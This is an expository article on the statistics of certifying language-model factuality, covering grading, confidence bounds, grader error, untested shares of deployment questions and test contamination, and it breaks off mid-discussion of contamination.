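# What a narrow factuality test can and cannot certify about a language model

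## What a factuality test measures

A factuality test estimates how often a language model gives false answers. People consult language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, about medicines, contracts and much else. The models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so users can seldom tell them apart by reading. Developers publish factuality scores for their models, and auditors, regulators and buyers then have to decide how much they can conclude from a score. They have few settled rules for doing so. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that ran until March 2026, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

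### From question to score

The tester collects questions with known answers and asks the model each one. A *grader*, which is a person or, often, another language model, compares each reply with the known answer and decides whether the reply is true. The tester then reports the share of replies that were false.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI. Human annotators wrote short questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, that each had a single indisputable answer. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept only the 4,326 questions on which the two agreed. A ChatGPT model grades each reply from the model being tested as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the team read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with the grader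 on two.

The reference answers were a larger source of error than the grader. Another annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, and from the mismatches Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty because the question was ambiguous, reputable sources contradicted each other, or more than one answer was right. A model that made no mistakes could therefore lose up to about three points on SimpleQA. A very low error rate on such a test is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the test is faulty.

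The grade "not attempted" matters because models differ in how often they decline to answer, so a model with more correct answers can also give more false ones. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% falsely. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answered only 5.1% correctly, but it declined most of the rest and answered 19.6% falsely. Newer models also differ widely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the same test and o4-mini on 1%. *Cortex* (2026) still uses the three grades, and its grader counts a reply too vague to make a factual claim as "not attempted".

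An auditor wants to know the *error rate*, which is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim, averaged over a stated distribution of questions. Abstentions do not count as errors because they contain no false claims. A system that declines every question therefore has an error rate of zero, which is why an error rate is hard to interpret without the abstention rate.

Other published figures look like error rates but measure something else. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 specialist questions, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not fully correct. GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Its wrong answers were therefore 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all the questions, which is its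 error rate in the sense above.

### An average over questions

Suppose that a model errs on 1% of questions about capital cities and on 41% of questions about the birthdays of minor painters. If 95 questions in 100 concern capitals, its error rate is 3%, and its maker can call it 97% truthful. If half of them do, the error rate is 21%. Nothing about the model has changed. In symbols, if P(q) is the share of questions of kind q, and e(q) is the chance that the answer to such a question contains a false claim, then

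error rate = Σ P(q) × e(q),

with the sum running over all kinds of question. The sentence "the model is 97% truthful" supplies no P, and until someone supplies one it has no definite meaning.

There are at least two candidates for P. The *test distribution* is the population of questions from which the tester drew the sample. The *deployment distribution* is the population of questions that users ask the deployed system. Similarly, a driving examiner picks a route from the streets around the test centre, but the new driver may later drive on motorways, on mountain roads and in snow.

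Questions in published tests often differ by design from the ones people ordinarily ask, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. The SimpleQA annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models had got it wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a group of tests from Google, used a stricter filter for the part that tests a model's memory. It started with questions that had interested many users, chose the least frequent topics among them, and kept only the questions that five openly available models had all failed to answer. GPT-5 scored 55.8% on the remaining questions. It would presumably score higher on ordinary questions, but the test can't show how much higher.

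OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, includes a benchmark of deliberately hard conversations and warns that the error rates on it "are not representative of average production traffic". That benchmark checks for disallowed content rather than falsehood, but the warning applies to any test built from difficult cases. In its system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI instead measured factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations.

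### Drawing the sample

A sample can represent a population only if the tester drew it in a suitable way. *Independent sampling* means drawing each question at random from the same population, with no draw affecting any other, as with rolls of a die. Five people from one household don't give five independent opinions, because people who live together tend to agree.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger unseen population, and the score as an estimate of the average over that population. Miller also shows that this estimate can be less certain when questions come in related groups. In the reading test DROP, many questions concern the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss several of them. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error (the usual measure of how far a score may stray by chance)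 was about three times as large as when he treated the questions as independent.

A test result may also apply only to the questions in the test. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the agency's publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the test's fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider population of similar questions. Each needs its own uncertainty calculation, and two models may differ clearly on the fixed set even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on the wider population.

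Readers usually want generalized accuracy, which presupposes that someone actually drew the questions from a wider population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions, including 7.0% that used it for all of them. Most of the others chose questions to fit a plan or a rule, or used whatever data was available. For those benchmarks, the wider population is an assumption (Miller himself calls it hypothetical), and an error bar around the score depends on that assumption.

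Some methods need a weaker condition than independence, called *exchangeability*. A set of cases is exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, so that a new case cannot be told apart from the earlier ones. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order was equally probable before the deal, but they are not independent, because dealing one ace makes another less likely. Daily temperatures from January to July are not exchangeable, because someone shown the readings in a scrambled order could make a fair guess at which came last. Independent draws from one fixed population are always exchangeable, but questions that arrive over a year of service may not be if what people ask changes with the seasons or the news.

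### True to the world, true to a document

"Factual" has two meanings in this literature. An answer can be true, meaning it agrees with the world, or *faithful*, meaning it agrees with a document that the user or the system supplied. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that is true but unfaithful. The supplied document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the model, asked what the document says, replies that they took place in Paris. An answer can also be faithful but false if the source is wrong or out of date. For example, an assistant that accurately summarises a withdrawn medicine leaflet may give a patient the wrong dose.

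Bang and colleagues extend the idea of faithfulness to a model's training data. A model whose training ended in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer was false by late 2024, but they would not call it a hallucination because it matched the model's training data.

Models with similar scores for faithfulness can have very different scores for truth. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.6% and 69.9% on answering from a supplied document, but 55.8% and 30.7% on questions answered from memory. The two parts of the suite differ in difficulty and grading, so the gap between one model's two scores means little by itself. The comparison between models is more informative, because a buyer who saw only the document scores would have thought the two were equal. The error rate defined above concerns truth, so a test of faithfulness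 measures it only if the documents are correct.

### Counting answers or counting claims

An answer can contain several claims, so testers may count either false claims or answers with at least one false claim, and the two error rates can be very different. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each true with probability 0.99, and errors are independent. The probability that the whole answer is true is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.90. The system is then wrong in 1% of its claims and about 10% of its answers.

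Errors in real responses may not be independent of one another. A chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5 shows error rates per claim and per response, based on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing turned on. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older model o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The average gpt-5-thinking response contained 7.2 correct claims, so about 7.5 claims in total. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses of that length would contain an incorrect claim, six times the share that OpenAI reports as containing a major one.

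Part of the difference must arise because the count by response leaves out minor errors. Errors may also cluster, so that a few responses have many and most have none. The chart does not separate these two effects, so it does not give the error rate as defined here, which counts any false claim and could be a good deal higher than 4.8%. The choice of count also affects comparisons. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of false claims fell by a factor of about 2.8, and the share of responses with a major error fell by a factor of about 4.6.

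### A dosage audit

Suppose an auditor examines an assistant that answers questions from the public. She draws 500 questions at random from a large pool about prescription dosages for adults. The assistant answers all 500, and a grader checks every answer against the reference. The grader finds a false claim in 15 answers, so the error rate in the sample is 3%.

The test distribution is the pool of adult dosage questions. The deployment distribution is wider because the assistant also receives other medical questions and legal ones, such as a parent's question about a feverish child or a tenant's question about how much notice a landlord must give. Neither would appear in the auditor's sample, whether it had 500 questions or 50,000, because the auditor draws only from the adult dosage pool.

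### What a "guarantee" may be

The company that runs the assistant now wants to tell its customers that the auditor's result guarantees the assistant's accuracy. People use "accuracy" to mean three different things.

The weakest claim is an *estimate*. "The assistant errs on 3% of adult dosage questions" uses the results from 500 questions to estimate the error rate across the pool they came from. Another 500 questions from the same pool would probably have given a somewhat different figure. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, describes a score as a noisy estimate of a population quantity and criticizes the field for mostly reporting it as if it were exact. The survey by Bean and colleagues supports this criticism, finding that only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

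A *confidence bound* is a limit computed from a sample by a method that would correctly bound the true error rate in a stated proportion of repeated samples. The auditor would say that the error rate on the pool is no higher than some figure above 3%, and would state how often her method gives a limit that is too low. Unlike the count of 15 false answers, this is an inference about the whole pool and may be wrong. If the grader misses some false answers, a bound that ignores this will be too low. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Feng and colleagues have shown how to calibrate an imperfect AI judge when the aim is to certify that a failure rate is below a tolerance.

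The word can also refer to a *procedure that alters answers* so that they meet a target. Conformal factuality, for example, removes uncertain claims from an answer until what remains is entirely true with a chosen probability. Unlike an estimate or a confidence bound, such a procedure changes what users receive. Answers become shorter, and some may lose the sentence the user needed. If the company turns on such a filter after the audit, the 3% no longer applies to the product it offers.

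## What a random sample proves inside its own domain

Suppose that in the dosage audit, the auditor drew each of her 500 questions independently from the adult dosage pool, the grader made no mistakes, and 15 answers contained a false claim. She can then calculate an upper bound on the error rate across the whole pool without a theory of how the model works.

### The exact bound

Each question is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "false" with probability p, where p is the error rate on the pool. The number of errors in n independent questions follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of seeing k errors or fewer is

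P(at most k errors) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The auditor knows n and k, and wants to rule out high values of p. If p were 4%, a sample of 500 would contain 15 errors or fewer about 15% of the time, so her result would be unremarkable. If p were 5%, she would see so few errors only 2% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, a method from 1934, is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%. For 15 errors in 500 it is 4.58%.

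She can therefore state with 95% confidence that the assistant errs on no more than 4.6% of the questions in the pool. Her method sets the bound too low in at most 5% of such audits. A larger sample brings the bound closer to the observed error rate, but slowly. If she found 150 errors in 5,000 answers, again 3%, the bound would be 3.4%.

The 5% risk also applies only to a single audit. Suppose a company submits five versions of its assistant, each with an error rate exactly at the permitted ceiling, and publishes only the best result. The chance that at least one version passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

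### Certifying very low error rates

The formula becomes much simpler when the auditor finds no errors. The probability that all n answers are true is (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. This is the *rule of three*, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n after n answers without an error.

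| Error rate to certify, at 95% confidence | Answers needed if none is false | Answers needed if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 | 474,385 |

A model needs an error rate well below the ceiling to reliably pass a test that allows no errors. A model that errs on 0.5% of questions meets a 1% ceiling, but it would finish 299 questions without an error only 22% of the time. Even a model that errs on 0.1% would fail about one time in four. An auditor can give good models a better chance by allowing a few errors and drawing more questions, as in the last column.

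### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars come from a simpler formula. The tester computes the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of errors in the sample, and adds a multiple of it to p̂. The central limit theorem justifies this in large samples, because the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). In the dosage audit, the standard error is 0.76 percentage points and the one-sided 95% limit is 3% + 1.645 × 0.76%, or 4.25%. But a model with a true error rate of 4.25% would produce 15 errors or fewer almost 10% of the time, so the auditor would be running about twice the 5% risk she states.

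The standard error formula does worse as errors become rarer. With no errors in the sample, the standard error is zero and so is the upper limit, even after only 20 questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows intervals collapsing in this way on a real 20-question test. The paper also simulates tests of models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all levels of accuracy, and coverage is lower when errors are rare. If a model errs on 1% of questions, 37% of 100-question samples will contain no errors, and each of those gives a zero-width interval that misses the true rate.

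Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide and recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval. The choice hardly matters for the dosage audit, where the Wilson upper limit is 4.53% and the Bayesian one, which starts from the assumption that all error rates are equally likely, is 4.57%. There is still a case for Clopper–Pearson in a certificate, because its risk of giving too low a bound never exceeds the stated level.

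### Questions that come in groups

Now suppose that the auditor drew 100 medicines at random and asked five questions about each. As with the reading passages in DROP, the answers about one medicine may all go wrong together, so her 500 answers hold less information than 500 independent ones would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of questions per group and r measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and the 500 questions are worth about 227 independent ones. With the same 3% of errors, the upper bound rises from 4.6% to about 5.6%.

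The value of r differs greatly between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. In groups of five, 500 questions would be worth about 126 independent ones in the first case and 436 in the second. Qiu then gave a small maths model repeated tests of 100 problems each. The standard deviation of its scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as with 100, but they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

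Miller corrects for grouping by adding a term to the variance for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is large when the model's answers to the two questions tend to go wrong together. On MGSM, a test of 250 maths problems each translated into several languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Asking one question many times also creates a group. Repeating the question averages out the randomness in the model's replies, but Miller warns against counting those replies as independent questions.

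These corrections need many groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a test that had only ten, the intervals still contained the true score only 85% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Qiu did better by estimating r from separate data and using it to widen the ordinary intervals, which then contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time in maths. An auditor who can choose her own questions can avoid the problem more easily by asking only one question about each medicine.

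### When the grader makes mistakes

All of these bounds apply to the share of answers that the grader marks as false. To get from there to the share that are false, the auditor needs two facts about the grader. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the chance that it flags a false answer, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the chance that it flags a true one. If R is the real error rate, then

share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R,

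and therefore

R = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the auditor's grader catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. It flagged 3% of the sample, so the corrected estimate of the model's error rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. If the grader never flagged a true answer, the estimate would be 0.03 / 0.80, or 3.75%. If it flagged 3% of true answers, the estimate would be zero, because the grader's mistakes could account for all 15 flags. Nearly all of an accurate model's answers are true, so even a small false positive rate can produce as many flags as the real errors do.

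The auditor has to estimate both rates, and that adds uncertainty. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that accounts for it. The auditor needs a small set of answers with human labels and a large set with labels from an AI judge, both from the same population. She chooses a ceiling α for the true error rate, and a risk ζ that she will accept of certifying a model at or above the ceiling. She runs the judge on the human-labelled answers to estimate its two rates, and then works out what share of answers the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the ceiling:

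α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

From α′ she subtracts a safety margin, and she certifies the model only if the judge flags a smaller share of the large set than the result. The margin is

z × √( α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ),

where N is the size of the large set, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of false and true answers in the human-labelled set, and z is 1.645 when ζ is 5%. The first term covers chance in the large set and the other two cover uncertainty about the judge.

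For example, suppose humans label 500 answers and find 15 false. The judge flags 12 of those 15 and 5 of the 485 true answers, then labels another 10,000. If the ceiling is 5%, the judge would flag about 5.0% of answers (α′) from a model exactly at the ceiling. The margin for sampling error is about 1.2 points, so the model passes only if the judge flags no more than 3.8% of the large set. The limit would be 4.6% if the auditor knew exactly how often the judge flags false answers and true ones. More than 90% of the variance used to calculate the margin comes from the human-labelled set, so another 100,000 judge-labelled answers would barely help. The judge is harder to check on an accurate model, which produces few false answers.

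Feng and colleagues prove that the test certifies a model that should fail with probability at most ζ, plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. In their experiments, which covered toxic comments and unsafe replies rather than factual errors, the rate of such mistakes stayed at the 5% they had set. But the extra terms may not be small when the auditor has only 15 false answers. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future remedy. The test does not limit the probability of refusing a model that should pass. The more reliable the model, the more accurate the judge has to be before this test improves on one that uses the human labels alone.

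A single judge may also treat one model's answers differently from another's. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 quality ratings from nine AI judges and found that adding judges reduces this error but adding questions does not. The effect may be smaller in true-or-false grading, since the judges rated on a six-point scale and the effect almost disappeared when they compared two answers side by side.

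### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A grader can also apply the wrong definition of an error. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers by asking three small open models 300 questions that had short reference answers. A human annotator labelled each answer for truth, consulting outside sources when the reference was not enough. Seven AI judges then labelled the same answers under different instructions. One set of instructions was to judge faithfulness to the reference, so a true detail missing from it could count as a hallucination. Another was to flag only contradictions and false claims.

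The difference was largest when GPT-5.4 judged Mistral-7B's answers. The human had marked 153 of the 300 answers as false. Under the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged all of those and also 144 of the 147 true answers, which would put Mistral-7B's error rate at 99% instead of 51%. The correction above can't give a reliable estimate here, because it divides by TPR − FPR, which is only 0.02, and so multiplies any chance variation in the flagged share by about 50. Under the truth instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 40 true answers and missed 17 false ones, which would put the error rate at 59%. Claude Opus 4.7's results were similar under the two sets of instructions.

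Most judges came closer to the human labels once they had the right instructions, but Llama-3-8B got worse on Mistral's answers. It missed 117 of the 153 false answers, and its labels would have given an error rate of 13%. This failure is the more dangerous one for a certificate because it makes an unreliable model look good. An auditor can find both problems with a small set of human labels, if the humans are judging truth. Human labels are also imperfect. In this study, one person supplied all 900, and a second person, who checked a third of them, agreed strongly but not completely.

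### Finding rare errors with fewer questions

The table above shows that certifying an error rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free answers. Measuring such a rate precisely takes far more. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999%), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that a standard error of one in a million would require about ten million answers. They reduce this number by asking a larger share of questions that the model is likely to get wrong, then correcting the estimate for this.

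The correction, called *importance sampling*, weights each failure by the question's probability in the original population divided by its probability in the tester's sample. If one kind of question makes up 1% of the population but half of the tester's draws, a failure on that kind counts as 0.02 and a failure on any other question counts as 1.98. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the error rate in the original population.

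To find the questions that cause failures, Kim and colleagues wrote nine templates for school maths problems, with blanks for names and numbers. Each template could produce about 100,000 problems. They began by filling the blanks at random, noted which values appeared in the failures, and drew those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds they mixed in some uniform draws, so that every question had some chance of being selected. The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the open model gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7.

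The method works because of this concentration. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, and most of the others were between 1 and 17. The factor of 156 applies to a system that answers each problem 16 times and takes the majority answer, which removes random slips and leaves systematic ones. With four answers per problem, the saving on the same template was only 6%. A user who receives a single reply faces a different error rate from the one in these results.

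The method also requires a tester who can list every possible question, knows how probable each one is, and can compute the right answer by formula. Adult dosage questions might partly fit, with blanks for the medicine and the patient's weight, but the questions people type into a general assistant do not. Unlike an auditor with a new model, Kim and colleagues could check their intervals against a near-exact failure rate, calculated from a billion resampled results, and they reported savings only where the intervals had proved reliable.

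When a model had no failures on a template in a million draws, the exact binomial bound gave an upper limit of 5.3 in a million on its failure rate. This is higher than the 3 in a million given by the rule of three because it comes from a 99% two-sided interval. The draws came from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per problem, so the model did not generate a million new answers.

### The population behind the bound

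In each of these calculations, the error rate is an average over the test distribution. Importance sampling changes which questions the tester asks, but the weighted result still describes the same population. The grader's two rates are also specific to that population, and a grader that recognises wrong doses may be poor at recognising wrong notice periods. If the model saw the pool's questions in training, the bound may not hold even for new questions about adult doses.

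## How much of what users ask a test covers

The dosage audit supports a claim about adult dosage questions, but the assistant's users also ask about many other things. *Coverage* is the share of deployment questions that the test could have sampled. The rest is the *untested share*, written ρ. If four in five of users' questions concern adult doses, coverage is 80% and ρ is 20%.

Sample size has no effect on coverage, so ρ stays at 20% no matter how many questions the auditor draws from her pool. Drawing 50 questions at random from everything users ask would give complete coverage, but with so few questions the confidence bound would be wide.

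### The range left by untested questions

Let e be the assistant's error rate on the kinds of question in the test, and u its error rate on all other kinds. The error rate in deployment is a weighted average of the two:

deployment error rate = (1 − ρ) × e + ρ × u.

The audit gives an estimate of e but no information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

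(1 − ρ) × e ≤ deployment error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × e + ρ.

The limits differ by ρ, whatever the value of e. The auditor's upper bound for e is 4.6%, so if ρ is 20%, the deployment error rate could be as high as 0.8 × 4.6% + 20%, or about 23.7%. Of that, 20 percentage points come from questions the test doesn't cover. For the company to get a certificate that the error rate is below 5%, ρ has to be less than about 0.4%, or roughly one question in 240.

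More dosage questions hardly help. The table gives the ceiling when 3% of the tested answers are false.

| Untested share ρ | 500 dosage questions | 5,000 dosage questions | Unlimited dosage questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 23.7% | 22.7% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 52.3% | 51.7% | 51.5% |

If ρ is 20%, even an auditor who knew the exact error rate on adult doses could conclude only that the deployment error rate is between 2.4% and 22.4%.

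This calculation assumes that e is the same in service as in the pool. If users misspell medicine names or ask mostly about new medicines, the assistant could do worse on adult doses than the audit suggests. Other bounds allow for a change in the mix of questions, as long as every kind of question users ask has some chance of appearing in the test.

In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) derived the same interval for random samples in which some people's outcomes are missing. Economists call this *partial identification* because the data limit a quantity to a range without fixing its value. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) describes an experiment on a group that makes up a known fraction of the population, which is a closer parallel to the audit. Even if the findings about that group apply to no one else, they limit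 what can be true of the whole population. The remaining range would persist even with unlimited observations from the same group, because it does not come from sampling error.

The auditor could narrow the range by making an assumption about u, the assistant's error rate on the untested questions. If she assumes that u is at most 20%, the ceiling falls from 23.7% to 7.7%. To lower it to 5%, she would have to assume that u is at most about 6.7%. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". He also points out that the data cannot refute an assumption about unobserved outcomes. For example, no result on adult doses could contradict an assumption about the assistant's error rate on tenancy law.

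The auditor can also sample the untested questions. Suppose she draws 100 at random from the other fifth of deployment questions and finds five false answers. The exact upper bound on u, the rate of false answers to these questions, is then about 10.2%, and the ceiling for the whole service drops to 5.7%. Testing another 4,500 questions about adult doses instead would have lowered the ceiling only to 22.7%. The 5.7% figure combines two bounds, each with a 5% risk of being too low, so the combined risk is up to 10%.

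### Estimating the untested share

The auditor also has to estimate ρ, which has been a given number so far. The most direct way is to draw a random sample from the company's logs and count the questions that fall outside the test. If 200 out of 1,000 logged questions are not about adult doses, the estimate of ρ is 20% and its 95% upper bound is 22.2%. Using the upper bound raises the ceiling on the error rate from 23.7% to 25.8%. To show that ρ is below 0.4%, she would need about 750 logged questions with none outside the test.

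Now suppose that the company pays for a wider test, with questions on every topic that appears in a sample of its logs. Some topics that users ask about will not have come up in the sample. The auditor cannot list them, but she can estimate their combined share of deployment questions:

estimated untested share = number of topics seen exactly once / number of questions sampled.

This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It works because random draws could have come in any order, so any question in the sample can be treated as a new one. If we set one question aside, its topic is missing from the others only if that topic occurred only once in the whole sample. The share of questions for which this happens is therefore the number of topics seen once, divided by the sample size.

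The algebra gives the same result. If topic k makes up a share p(k) of deployment questions, then the average number of topics that occur exactly once in n questions is

Σ n × p(k) × (1 − p(k))^(n − 1).

Dividing by n gives Σ p(k) × (1 − p(k))^(n − 1), the probability that a new question has a topic that none of n − 1 earlier questions had. The estimate is therefore slightly too high for a sample of n, but the error hardly matters when n is large.

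Suppose the auditor sorts 2,000 logged questions into 140 topics, and 30 of those topics occur only once. Her estimate of ρ is 30/2,000, or 1.5%. If the wider test gave an upper bound of 4.6% on the topics it covers, the ceiling for the service would be 6.0%.

The estimate depends heavily on how she defines a topic. If she treats each medicine and each legal right as its own topic, perhaps 500 topics occur only once, and the estimate becomes 25%. If her only topics are health, law and everything else, none will occur only once, and the estimate is zero. But broad topics make e less believable even as they make ρ small. "Health" puts adult doses together with a feverish child, and there is little reason to think that the assistant errs equally often on both.

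Sorting errors also affect the estimate of ρ. If the classifier wrongly assigns each of 20 questions out of the 2,000 (1%) its own topic, it adds 20 topics that occur once, and the estimate rises by one percentage point.

The Good–Turing formula gives an estimate without a confidence bound. To get a bound, the auditor can fix her list of topics using one sample, then count the questions in a fresh sample whose topics are not on the list. If there are 15 out of 1,000, the exact upper bound on ρ is 2.3%. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) similarly uses fresh samples to estimate how much of a distribution a short list leaves out.

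### What people ask a chatbot

Most outsiders cannot sample a company's logs, but they can consult published studies of real use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations. According to Harvard's summary, the study used about 1.1 million de-identified conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Language models sorted them, and no one on the research team saw what users had written.

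These shares give a rough idea of how little a typical factuality test covers. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts seeking information at 24% of ChatGPT use. A test made up of short factual questions, such as SimpleQA, belongs mostly in that category. Even if it covered every kind of question in that category, the uncovered share, ρ, would be 76%. That includes the 29% of use that is practical guidance, where an answer may well contain factual claims that affect what someone does.

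Topic size also affects coverage in real data. Talwar cites a study of ChatGPT by Eloundou and colleagues in which 66 specific tasks accounted for more than 30% of prompts. A tester who wrote questions for all 66 might still leave out most of what people ask, but could claim to cover nearly 80% by using three broad topics instead.

An estimate of ρ also goes out of date as usage changes. The United Nations University reports that seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of use, and writing fell from 36% to 24%. If a test had covered everything except information-seeking, ρ would have risen by ten points without any change in the model or the test.

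### Tests on production questions

A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by taking its test questions from its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the prompts in its ChatGPT traffic test as representative of real conversations. If they are, ρ is close to zero for ChatGPT at that time. ρ may be much larger for a company that builds a legal assistant on the same model.

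OpenAI's chart of results from that test, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also covers two models that answer without extended reasoning. gpt-5-main made a major error in 11.6% of responses and GPT-4o in 20.6%. The system card also reports that, on SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the questions falsely and o3 46%. A buyer who compared these SimpleQA results would have expected gpt-5-thinking to be a small improvement over o3. On production prompts, o3 made a major error in 22.0% of responses and gpt-5-thinking in 4.8%.

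The SimpleQA figure also shows how the formula can mislead when a model's error rate on a test differs from its error rate on the requests the test is taken to represent. If SimpleQA were a fair sample of information-seeking, which makes up 24% of use, the deployment error rate of gpt-5-thinking would be at least 0.24 × 40%, or 9.6%. That is twice the 4.8% that OpenAI found in its production test. Some of the difference may be due to minor errors, which the 4.8% leaves out. But the model could also search the web in the production test, and SimpleQA's questions are hard by design, so its 40% error rate does not estimate how often the model errs on ordinary requests for information.

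The production test also has weaknesses. OpenAI's description gives no sample size, so readers can't calculate a confidence bound. The grader was a language model with web access, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the humans did. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the reported error rate of 4.5% per claim.

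Results from different editions of such a test may not be comparable. Aigazine's unsigned summary of the later GPT-5.2 system card reports that GPT-5 Thinking made a major error in 7.3% of responses and that about 1.1% of its claims were false. The corresponding figures in the original card were 4.8% and 4.5%. If the summary is accurate, the first rate rose by half and the second fell by three quarters for what appears to be the same model, so either the prompts or the method must have changed. The summary is a weak source, but it suggests that a certificate based on a production test should identify the edition used.

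A production test also needs a random sample of the traffic. OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-6 Astra instead used challenging requests selected from production.

### Questions the model has already seen

A test with good coverage can still mislead if the model saw the questions in training, a problem called *contamination*. The model may have memorised the answers, so its score is weak evidence of how well it answers other questions on the same topic. Talwar, citing Jacovi and colleagues, describes two ways this happens. Developers collect web pages that contain the test, and they may also train on questions that testers send to a closed model. Contamination can also pass from one model to another, because developers increasingly use large models to write training data for smaller ones.

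There is good evidence that this affects scores. Among the studies Talwar reviews, one found that several models did markedly worse on multiple-choice tests when the researchers shuffled the options. Others found that scores on a well-known set of school arithmetic problems did not accurately measure performance on new ones, although the two still correlated. In image recognition, models scored lower on fresh test images but kept nearly the same ranking. An old test may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but useless for certifying an error rate.

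Talwar asks what an evaluator can conclude when contamination is possible. In the basic version, someone draws n questions at random from the population of interest and gives them, with the correct answers, to both the developer and the evaluator. The developer may use them in any way, including memorising them all. The evaluator sees the model's answers to those questions and must estimate its error rate over the whole population.

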